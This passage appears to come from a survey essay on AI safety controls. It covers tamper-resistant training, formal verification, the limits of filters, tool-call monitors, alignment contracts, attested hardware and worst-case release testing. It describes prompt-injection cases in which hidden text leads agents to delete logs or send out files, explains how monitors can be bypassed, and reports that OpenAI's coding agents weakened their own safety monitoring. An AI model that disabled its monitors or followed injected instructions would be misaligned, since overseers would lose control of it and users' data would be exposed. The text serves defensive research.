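The order of the training data can also change recovery time, even when the information in the data stays the same. Rosati and colleagues prove this for a model that has a single weight θ and outputs θ for every input. Its loss on an example with target y is ½(θ − y)².

The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on T = 4 examples, one step each, with a learning rate of η = 0.5. Each step moves the weight halfway to that example's target. Three examples are safe and have a target of 0. The fourth is harmful, and a coin toss sets its target Y to +1 or −1. Suppose Y = +1.

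1. If the harmful example comes last, the weight stays at 0 for three steps and then moves to 0.5.
2. If the harmful example comes first, the weight moves to 0.5, and the safe examples then halve it three times, to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625.

In general, a harmful example at position i, counting from 0, leaves a weight of η(1 − η)^(T−i−1) × Y.

The attacker now trains on the harmful example with a learning rate of γ = 0.5. Each step halves the distance to the target, which divides the loss by four. The table shows when the loss falls to ε = 0.05. In the last row, the developer filtered out the harmful example, so the weight never left 0.

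| Harmful example | Weight at release | Loss at release | After one step | After two steps | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 1 step |
| First | 0.0625 | 0.439 | 0.110 | 0.027 | 2 steps |
| Filtered out | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 2 steps |

In the first two rows, the weight has the same sign as Y, so anyone who inspects it can tell how the coin landed. Both models contain the same information, but one takes twice as long to recover. The filtered model contains none of it, yet takes no longer to recover than the model trained on the harmful example first.

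A single weight is a very simple model, and a difference of one step has no practical importance. To see whether order matters in a language model, the researchers moved a fixed block of training on one task to different points in the training of Pythia-160M. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. For sorting news stories, the effect was sharp near the end of training, while for generating text the trend was less clear. The researchers didn't measure how much information the weights held in these runs, so only the one-weight proof shows that this amount can stay the same.

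### Re-testing the Deep Ignorance models

Filtering had produced the most durable results in the unlearning tests, so Rosati and colleagues re-tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and kept 100 others for testing. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they used three random seeds. They also made a copy of each model with different weights but the same outputs, intending the filtered copy to train faster than its original and the unfiltered copy to train more slowly.

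| | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After the change, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one without removing any data. A developer who compares the recovery times of two released models may therefore be measuring arbitrary differences in how their weights are represented.

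The results don't establish the paper's further suggestion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once this is taken into account. On the held-out questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on, the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though that gap is uncertain with only 100 questions and three runs. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers sped up only the filtered model. The unfiltered model might have a faster version too, and by the paper's own argument, a certificate has to hold for the fastest version of each model. The attack was very short, at 293 updates compared with 10,000 steps in the original study.

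Work on protein models supports the same conclusion as the re-test, though less strongly. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models that biologists use to study and design proteins. It reports that filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely unchanged, but that the effect did not necessarily last when someone fine-tuned the model.

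### Guarantees against particular attackers

Since a certificate can't cover every attacker, researchers have looked for guarantees that cover some. They also want a defence that slows harmful training and leaves other training alone. The February paper suggested doing this by tying the high curvature to particular kinds of data. A July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and others, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, takes up the idea. Rosati and colleagues describe the guarantees in this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions". The guarantees limit how fast training converges for attackers who satisfy those assumptions, but don't cover other attackers. The February paper also argues that its limit applies to any method that works by maximising training time on unsafe data. If so, one of the assumptions must be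 that the attacker won't enlarge the model to undo the defence.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines curvature with plateaus, regions where the loss is nearly flat. Training moves slowly there because the slopes are close to zero. In version two of the two-weight model, they were exactly zero. The paper gives bounds on the largest and smallest curvature and a way to estimate them with less computation, since calculating curvature directly takes too much computation for a large model. It reports that the treated models resisted harmful fine-tuning and could still learn most ordinary tasks, which SpecDef prevents. As with SpecDef, the theory is about the shape of the loss, and the evidence of resistance comes from experiments.

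A provider that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights can enforce such assumptions, including the one about model size, because customers can't enlarge the model or rewrite its weights before training begins. A certificate for the provider's training procedure would therefore be worth having, though it would be useless for a model that anyone can download. Customers would still choose the data, so the certificate would have to hold for every dataset the provider accepts.

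## Can a learned safety control be verified completely?

A certificate for a training procedure would not establish whether a control makes the right decisions while the weights stay the same. Anderson required a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, so that its decisions could be verified. A linear probe seems small enough, but it may not be the whole mechanism.

### Does the network belong in the trusted computing base?

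A probe might enforce a policy against harmful answers by reading the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Misleading activations can defeat the probe even if it works as designed, so enforcement also depends on the network. On this view, the trusted computing base includes all eight billion weights. A steering vector also depends on the network, because the layers after it determine how the vector changes the text.

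One objection is that the network need not be trusted because it is what the control restrains. Software fault isolation likewise does not treat an extension as trusted, even though the extension's code determines every address it writes to.

A component is outside the trusted computing base for a claim if the claim would still hold after an attacker replaced that component with the worst one they could write. Software fault isolation meets this test because it confines any extension, however hostile. The claim "the software stops every answer that scores above 0.9" also meets it, because it is true whatever network produces the activations. The claim "the software stops every harmful answer" would not hold, because a hostile network could pair harmful text with a low score. The network is therefore inside the trusted computing base for the claim about harmful answers, which is the one that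 matters to the public.

A better objection is that Anderson wanted a small mechanism only because people had to analyse it. A network with fixed weights is a formula, and if a computer could prove properties of the whole formula, the network's size might not matter.

### What a verifier proves

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem as deciding whether

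ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

where f is the network, X is a region of possible inputs and ψ is a property of the output, such as staying below a limit. The verifier searches for an input in X that breaks the property, and the property is proved if the verifier can show that none exists. A test checks one input at a time, but a proof covers the whole region.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. In one example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1 and feed two neurons, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The output is z = y₁ + y₂.

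1. Each neuron lies between −2 and 2.
2. Adding the two ranges puts z between −4 and 4.
3. In fact x₂ cancels out, so z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

The computed range contains the true one, so it is safe to rely on, but it is twice as wide. Suppose the rule is that z must not exceed 3. The rule holds, but the verifier can't confirm it from a range that goes up to 4. It can split each input's range in half at 0, which gives four smaller regions, and check each one. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, for instance, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so z is at most 3. The computed range for z doesn't exceed 3 in the other three regions either, so the rule is proved.

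Better methods track how neurons depend on the same inputs, and would find the exact range here immediately. Without this tracking, errors grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate ranges, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and about 790 in a six-layer one.

Many networks also contain ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a straightforward solver may have to consider every one (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a solver that delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. It also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any problem of a standard logical type into a question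 about a network. This means no known algorithm can verify every ReLU network quickly, though a particular one may still be easy to verify.

### The networks and properties in the competitions

An annual competition compares the best verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural network verification an open problem. The next round had 3,618 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The average time limit was a little over two minutes. The table shows some of the networks and what the organisers asked about them.

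| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds in every state within set bounds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about turn advice over ranges of five flight variables |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays correct under small changes to the image |
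| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

The strongest properties have been proved for the smallest networks. A proof about an image classifier covers slight variations of one picture, while a proof about a safety certificate covers every state the machine can be in. BarrierSteer would need something like the second kind of proof, but its learned barriers are far larger than the certificates in the table.

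Of the networks in the table, the vision transformers are built most like language models. Their designers gave them only two or three layers so that they could be verified at all, and they label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers and 58 times as many as VGG-16. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% on some networks by sharing the weights between two processors, which helps but is a tiny saving compared with these differences in size.

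The verifier also has to be correct. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and a newcomer with a late bug 955 times. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold in practice. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program could check. Users would then need to trust only that program.

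### No formal definition of harm

Faster verifiers could eventually close the gap in scale, but someone would still have to specify the input set X and the property ψ. For an image classifier, X can be all the pictures that differ from a given one by an amount too small to see. Text has no such neighbourhood, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. The property ψ would have to be "not harmful", and nobody has a formula for that.

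Researchers work around this in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, which uses classifiers for messages to chatbots, such as messages asking whether the chatbot is human. They reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produced the lists, so a new rewording could land outside the box.

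Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used boxes to verify classifiers that detect toxic text. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier, recorded the activations just before the final layer, and drew boxes around them. The final layer works like a linear probe, so its lowest score anywhere in a box has an exact formula:

lowest score = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits for activation i. Take the earlier probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and two harmful prompts with activations (1, 0) and (2, 2). Both score 1, a probability of 0.73, so the probe catches them at a threshold of 0.5. But the box around them also contains (1, 2), which scores −1, a probability of 0.27. The box fails, even though there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

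Every box failed for all three classifiers, which were built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama version had classified 98.5% of test prompts correctly. Each classifier gave scores of 0.07 or less to some of the toxic prompts inside its boxes, so empty corners were not the only cause of failure. Any box that contains a missed prompt has to fail, and running the classifier on the same prompts would have revealed those mistakes.

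Even a pass would have shown little. On Llama, a single box contained the activations of only 23% of held-out toxic prompts. The researchers also replaced the boxes with probability distributions fitted to the activations. At the standard threshold, the classifiers caught an estimated 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures again measure how often the classifiers err, and they depend on how well the distributions fit. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verified only the final layer and not the transformer behind it, so their proof leaves out almost all of the trusted computing base.

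### Filters outside the model

A developer could instead use a separate filter that reads only text and so does not depend on the model's activations. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on such filters.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of attack prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these attack prompts from the innocent ones. A fast filter that blocked 90% of the attacks would therefore block about 90% of the innocent prompts too. The filter's developer may query the model in advance, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals when it runs.

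The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Other theorems in the paper drop the requirement that the filter be faster than the model:

| Filter reads | Filter's computing power | Assumption | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles | A model and a source of attacks |
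| Prompts | Any practical amount | One-way functions | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Any practical amount | Public-key encryption | A model with a public key, which the filter also knows |
| Prompts and answers | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles | A model and a standard of harm |

"Any practical amount" means any running time that grows no faster than a polynomial. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

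The proof in the last row relies on a specially chosen standard of harm as well as a specially chosen model, and neither the filter nor the model has access to that standard while running. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter would be easy to build if harm were easy to recognise. Their theorem therefore matters for cases where judging an answer is hard. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client.

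The main theorem does not cover activation probes. A probe reads the activations after the model has done its slow computation, so it doesn't have to repeat that work. This is a reason to put controls inside the model, but it doesn't show that any particular probe would succeed.

### How much the theorems rule out

Each theorem shows that some model defeats the filters, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a weakness that experts had considered theoretical. Their warning is fair for anyone running a model that someone else may have tampered with, much as the tiger team planted a trap door in an operating system. But the theorems don't estimate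 how often a filter fails on an ordinary model, so they don't conflict with the low miss rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Existence proofs can also favour the defender. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate. If no algorithm can decide the policy, however, there is no general method for building such a filter, and it would have to block infinitely many permitted texts, even if almost none of them ever came up.

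A developer can avoid these difficulties by narrowing the policy. A simple program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, in a number of steps equal to the length of the text. If a model writes only programs that are guaranteed to stop within a known number of steps, a monitor can run each one in isolation to see whether it does anything forbidden. But a narrower policy covers less. For example, a list of banned phrases misses every paraphrase.

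The main theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer might as well replace the model with such a filter, and would still have to make sure the filter was aligned. The first objection does not necessarily hold, because a model trained only to judge answers may be worth running even if it uses as much compute as the model that writes them. The second is harder to answer, because a filter that powerful is no easier to verify than the model it checks.

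These results support the claim that no efficient filter outside the model can be guaranteed to work for every untrusted model and every standard of harm. Ball and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, but the two can be separated when the judgment is simple enough. For example, the bounds register on the HIS 635 checked every address correctly without analyzing the program that requested it. Combining intelligence and judgment in one network would not provide a guarantee either, because an evaluator would still have to verify billions of weights without a formal definition of harm to verify them against.

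## What would a control that cannot be bypassed require?

Proving that a check decides correctly does not protect a system if an attacker can switch the check off. The requirements for a control that cannot be bypassed follow from the ways a control can fail.

### Four conditions

An attacker must be unable to modify the weights or the code that runs them, because changing either could change the control. The code needs as much protection as the weights because steering vectors, probes and blocking thresholds are all settings in the serving software. The weights need protection whenever the control depends on them. For example, a probe trained on one set of weights may be inaccurate on activations from another, so someone who fine-tunes the model can weaken the probe without changing the probe itself. A check that doesn't use the model needs this protection only for its own code.

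An attacker might also bypass the control by running the model without it. The control must therefore apply to every run and every cached answer, including retries and runs on test servers.

A check that always runs may still lack the information it needs. If two runs give the check identical inputs, but the policy forbids one and permits the other, the check must get one of them wrong. The policy must therefore be decidable from the check's inputs. "Never send customer records outside the company" is a precise rule, but a monitor that can read only the address on an encrypted message can't apply it. "Never give harmful help" has a more basic problem, because nobody has defined it exactly.

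Finally, a check with all the necessary information may still contain a mistake, and an attacker needs only one, so someone must be able to verify the whole check.

Anderson's three requirements cover everything here except decidability, which his panel's access matrix mostly took care of.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A provider that hosts a model can keep the weights and the serving code away from people who only send text. It can also route every request through a check and, as Zhang and colleagues' system does, withhold any answer whose check didn't run. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the provider has to retest its probes and steering vectors. These protections fail if someone steals the weights.

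The provider also has to consider the agents that work on its own systems. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents doing routine coding tasks had weakened its internal safety monitoring. A hosted model can therefore fail the condition on reach even if no outsider gets in. To meet that condition, the provider would have to deny its agents access to the monitoring code and to the accounts that can change it.

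Someone who downloads a model can change any of its weights and delete any check the developer supplied, no matter how the developer trained the model. A downloaded model therefore fails the condition on reach and the condition that every run must pass through the check. The other two conditions can still hold. For example, a verified filter for banned phrases is as correct on a laptop as on a server, but this doesn't help if the person who downloaded the model can remove the filter.

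These failures concern whoever holds the weights. A hospital that downloads a model and hosts it for its staff can keep both the weights and the check out of their reach.

### What attested hardware proves

Users of a hosted model normally have to take the provider's word that a check is running. Attested hardware can give them evidence. It contains a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor designed so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read or alter what happens inside. Attestation works roughly like this:

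1. When a program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the provider promised to run.

If the program includes a blocking threshold and the provider quietly raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the hash no longer matches.

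*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes using attested hardware for safety monitoring. AI companies monitor conversations for signs of harm, but they could use the same equipment for surveillance, and customers can't see which is happening. Under the proposal, the AI company and the customer both sign a monitoring plan. An open-source language model then carries out the plan inside the attested hardware, and any change of scope requires new signatures from both sides. Even if their contract forbids the company to keep the customer's data, the company gets the safety results it needs and the customer can confirm that the monitoring stays within the plan.

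Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code classifies conversations correctly. If the classifier misses one harmful conversation in twenty, the hardware still produces a valid signature for each of the twenty. Attestation is good evidence that nobody has replaced the check, and if the attested program includes the release software, it can also help show that every run passed through the check. It can't make a vague policy decidable or find mistakes in the classifier.

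A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only an attested chip running approved software could decrypt them. Customers could then run the model on their own hardware without being able to read or change the weights. Such a model would no longer be open-weight, and the protection would depend on the chip resisting attacks by its owner. Anderson's panel assumed that the machine was physically secure.

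### Checking actions instead of activations

Rules about an agent's actions are easier to state than rules about its activations, because a request to delete a file has to name the file. A developer can therefore check what the agent tries to do and leave the model's internal computation alone.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue for this approach in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, using the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One paper contains hidden instructions to send private files elsewhere. The model receives the researcher's request and the attacker's text as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence reliably shows who wrote which part. An attacker can imitate any marker that the model has learned to associate with genuine instructions.

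According to one proof, no amount of training can guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart. The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that an attacker can always find text that crosses a learned boundary. But the history of computer security supports its conclusion. Databases faced similar attacks when programs mixed commands with text typed by users, and the reliable remedy was to send the two through separate channels.

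In this design, the model can only propose an action from a fixed list. An ordinary program allows or denies the proposal by applying fixed rules to facts such as who the user is. A trusted component then carries out the allowed actions. If the program is correct and every action goes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. Persuasive text has no effect on the decision because the rules don't take it as input.

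### One tool call through a monitor

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a working monitor for tool calls. Suppose an agent is summarising customer feedback, and text hidden in it leads the model to request a database command that would list all users and then delete the audit log.

1. Software in the agent's program intercepts the request, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server, and pauses the agent.
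2. The server extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it marks the request as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack. The content counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous command can't pass just because the tool has a harmless name.
4. It checks the request against the operator's policies.
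5. It then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent stays paused during a review, which can last up to five minutes.
6. It signs a record of the decision and links it to the previous record, so that anyone can detect later changes to the log.

In a demonstration, AEGIS blocked a destructive database command of this kind in 6.2 milliseconds, before it reached the database. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless requests, and all six were database queries that resembled attacks.

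AEGIS doesn't meet all four conditions. It checks only requests that go through the software it has modified, so an action that reaches a tool by another route isn't checked. The 22 patterns only approximate what is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss new kinds of attack, and 48 known examples can't show how often it would.

### A theorem that assumes nothing about the agent

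A monitor can do better if its operator states exactly what the agent may do. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, study agents that companies hire to look for weaknesses in their websites. These agents need to be able to attack, but only the client's own systems. The operator writes a contract, and the monitor allows an action e only if it passes five tests:

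- Its target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract allows that type of action.
- The contract doesn't explicitly forbid it.
- It stays within every budget.
- Any data that the action is declared to send goes to an approved recipient.

The budget test uses the history of actions so far. If B(r) is the limit on resource r, the action must satisfy

cost of e + total cost of earlier actions ≤ B(r)

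If an agent is limited to 10,000 web requests, the monitor allows the 10,000th and blocks the 10,001st.

The paper's example contract covers every website under example.com. The agent may use only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read information, and may report only to the operator. The table shows how the monitor handles six requests.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET from api.example.com | Allow | In scope |
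| HEAD from login.example.com | Allow | In scope |
| GET from api.example.com, which replies with a redirect to admin.example-corp.com | Allow | The site requested is in scope |
| GET from admin.example-corp.com | Deny | Outside the scope |
| POST to api.example.com | Deny | The contract doesn't allow POST |
| GET that would carry data to an outside site | Deny | Outside the scope, and not an approved recipient |

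Hidden instructions on a web page prompted the last request. The monitor doesn't need to detect them, because it would refuse that request whatever prompted it.

Let P be any finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes, and let Run_C(P) be the actions that actually happen under contract C. The theorem is

Run_C(P) satisfies C, for every P

The proof works through the sequence one action at a time. Before the agent acts, the record is empty and breaks no rule. If the monitor denies an action, the record stays the same, and if it allows one, that action has passed all five tests, so the record satisfies the contract after every step. The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

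The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so even a hostile model stays outside the trusted computing base. Only the monitor, the points where it intercepts actions, and the contract have to be correct.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what enforcement requires: every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect, the monitor receives a correct description of it, and a denied action never happens. Meeting these conditions takes care even for web requests. Encryption hides whether a request is a GET or a POST, so a monitor in the operating system, which receives the request after encryption, can't apply the contract above. The monitor has to run earlier, such as in the tool that creates the request. David and colleagues provide the contract language and the proof, but not a working system that meets these assumptions.

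New tools are another difficulty, because no general method can determine in advance whether a program will ever attempt a forbidden action. The monitor avoids this problem by checking each action when it is attempted, but a tool with direct access to the hardware could bypass the monitor. The researchers therefore require agents to run new tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment whose only way out is through the monitor.

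The theorem covers only what the contract's description of an action includes. Here the description includes the website and the type of request but not the content, so the guarantee does not cover information hidden inside a permitted request. An operator could add more detail to the description, but the monitor would have to extract each added detail correctly.

### Missed abuses and constant prompts

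A contract for website testing can list the permitted sites, but an agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer may need thousands of different tools. Even a short command can start a program that does almost anything. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) measures the resulting drawbacks.

Many coding agents ask for the user's approval before running a risky command, but the agent writes the description the user reads. An attacker who controls the agent can describe a destructive command as a change to editor settings. In Weng's design, a separate program works out what the command would do and shows that to the user. If it can't determine this, it marks the command "uninspectable" and still asks for approval. The program also ties the approval to a hash of the exact command, so the agent can't substitute a different one after the user approves.

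Weng tested a prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. One lists ways to abuse ordinary tools, and the other gives examples of normal use.

| | Abuses | Normal uses |
|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Passed without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted with a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |

Every abuse that passed silently used a tool on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Most of the normal commands that it marked uninspectable used tools missing from that list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed abuses. Weng concludes that a monitor that examines only the command can be set to favor either fewer prompts or fewer missed abuses, but can't avoid the trade-off. Better analysis can still improve the trade-off. Adding one missing check and broadening two others cut the silent passes from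 15.0% to 10.0%.

The prototype asked for approval on 90.0% of the abuses and 95.9% of the normal commands, so a user can't judge from the presence of a prompt alone whether a command is dangerous. Someone who sees a prompt for almost every command will probably start approving commands without reading the prompts. Prompts that name a specific danger are much more informative, but they covered less than a third of the abuses.

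The 87.0% figure probably overstates the burden on a typical programmer, because the collection of 6,503 tools counts rarely used tools as much as everyday ones, and a user could add everyday tools to the trusted list. The 10.0% figure may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows the list can choose one of the 133 abuses that passed. The prototype also doesn't force every command through the check or protect the approval screen from the agent, and Weng assumes that other software does both.

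An earlier version of the prototype recorded no silent passes on Weng's own test set, although it was letting common abuses through. This is a reason to be cautious about AEGIS's perfect score on its developers' own suite.

### Harm in text alone

Checking actions doesn't prevent harm caused by the text itself. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation, which prevents actions that the policy forbids, from overall safety. For example, their design would allow a user who has permission to send email to send a threatening one.

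A chatbot with no tools can take only one action, which is to release its answer. A monitor can establish who asked and whether that person may use the service. But to decide whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, the monitor has to judge the text, so it has the same limits as a text filter. Agents face a smaller version of this problem whenever they write a report or code that a person will use later.

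An operator can avoid having to judge free-form text by restricting what the model may release. For example, a medical booking system could let the model choose only an appointment time and one of twenty prepared replies. A simple program could check those outputs exactly, but the system would lose most of what makes a language model useful.

### Proving that the monitor works

A monitor outside the model is ordinary software. Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but they have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because proofs about compiled code cover the instructions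 that the processor runs, they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that these programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

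A proof of this kind would be valuable because an attacker who can crash a monitor or corrupt its memory may be able to get past it. But a monitor that never crashes could still allow every request. Ruling that out requires a proof that the monitor makes the right decisions, which in turn requires a precise statement of what those decisions are. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about AI-written proofs in general. A checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

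The alignment contract supplies such a specification for actions, because its five tests define the right decision for every request. David and colleagues' Lean proof covers the design, so the next step would be to prove that a real monitor's code carries out the five tests. That looks achievable because Weng's prototype is about 500 lines long, although it isn't written to a specification as exact as the contract. Attested hardware could then show that the verified program was the one running. The points where the monitor intercepts actions would also need proofs, as would the operating system if an agent could use it to bypass the monitor.

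No comparable specification exists for a probe that detects harmful answers, so cheaper proofs can't show that it catches them all.

### Testing the worst case before release

The developer of an open-weight model can't control how it is used or modified after release, so deciding whether to release it is the developer's most effective control. Testing the version meant for release mainly measures how well its refusals work, and an attacker can train those away, as the failures of tamper-resistant training show. The developer can instead remove the safeguards before release and measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

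OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They didn't release the resulting weights.

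They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and with open-weight models that an attacker could already download. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3.

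The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers hadn't given the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

The study also gives some evidence on data filtering. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Halving the data therefore had no clear effect, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which removed every document it matched, did make a difference.

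Worst-case testing doesn't rely on any safeguard surviving, but it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of its time. Wallace and colleagues expected limited gains from further training because gpt-oss had already had a great deal of it. However, later attackers may have better methods and cheaper computing, and OpenAI can't recall the weights. If every developer compares its new model with those already available, each release can add only a little risk while the total keeps rising.
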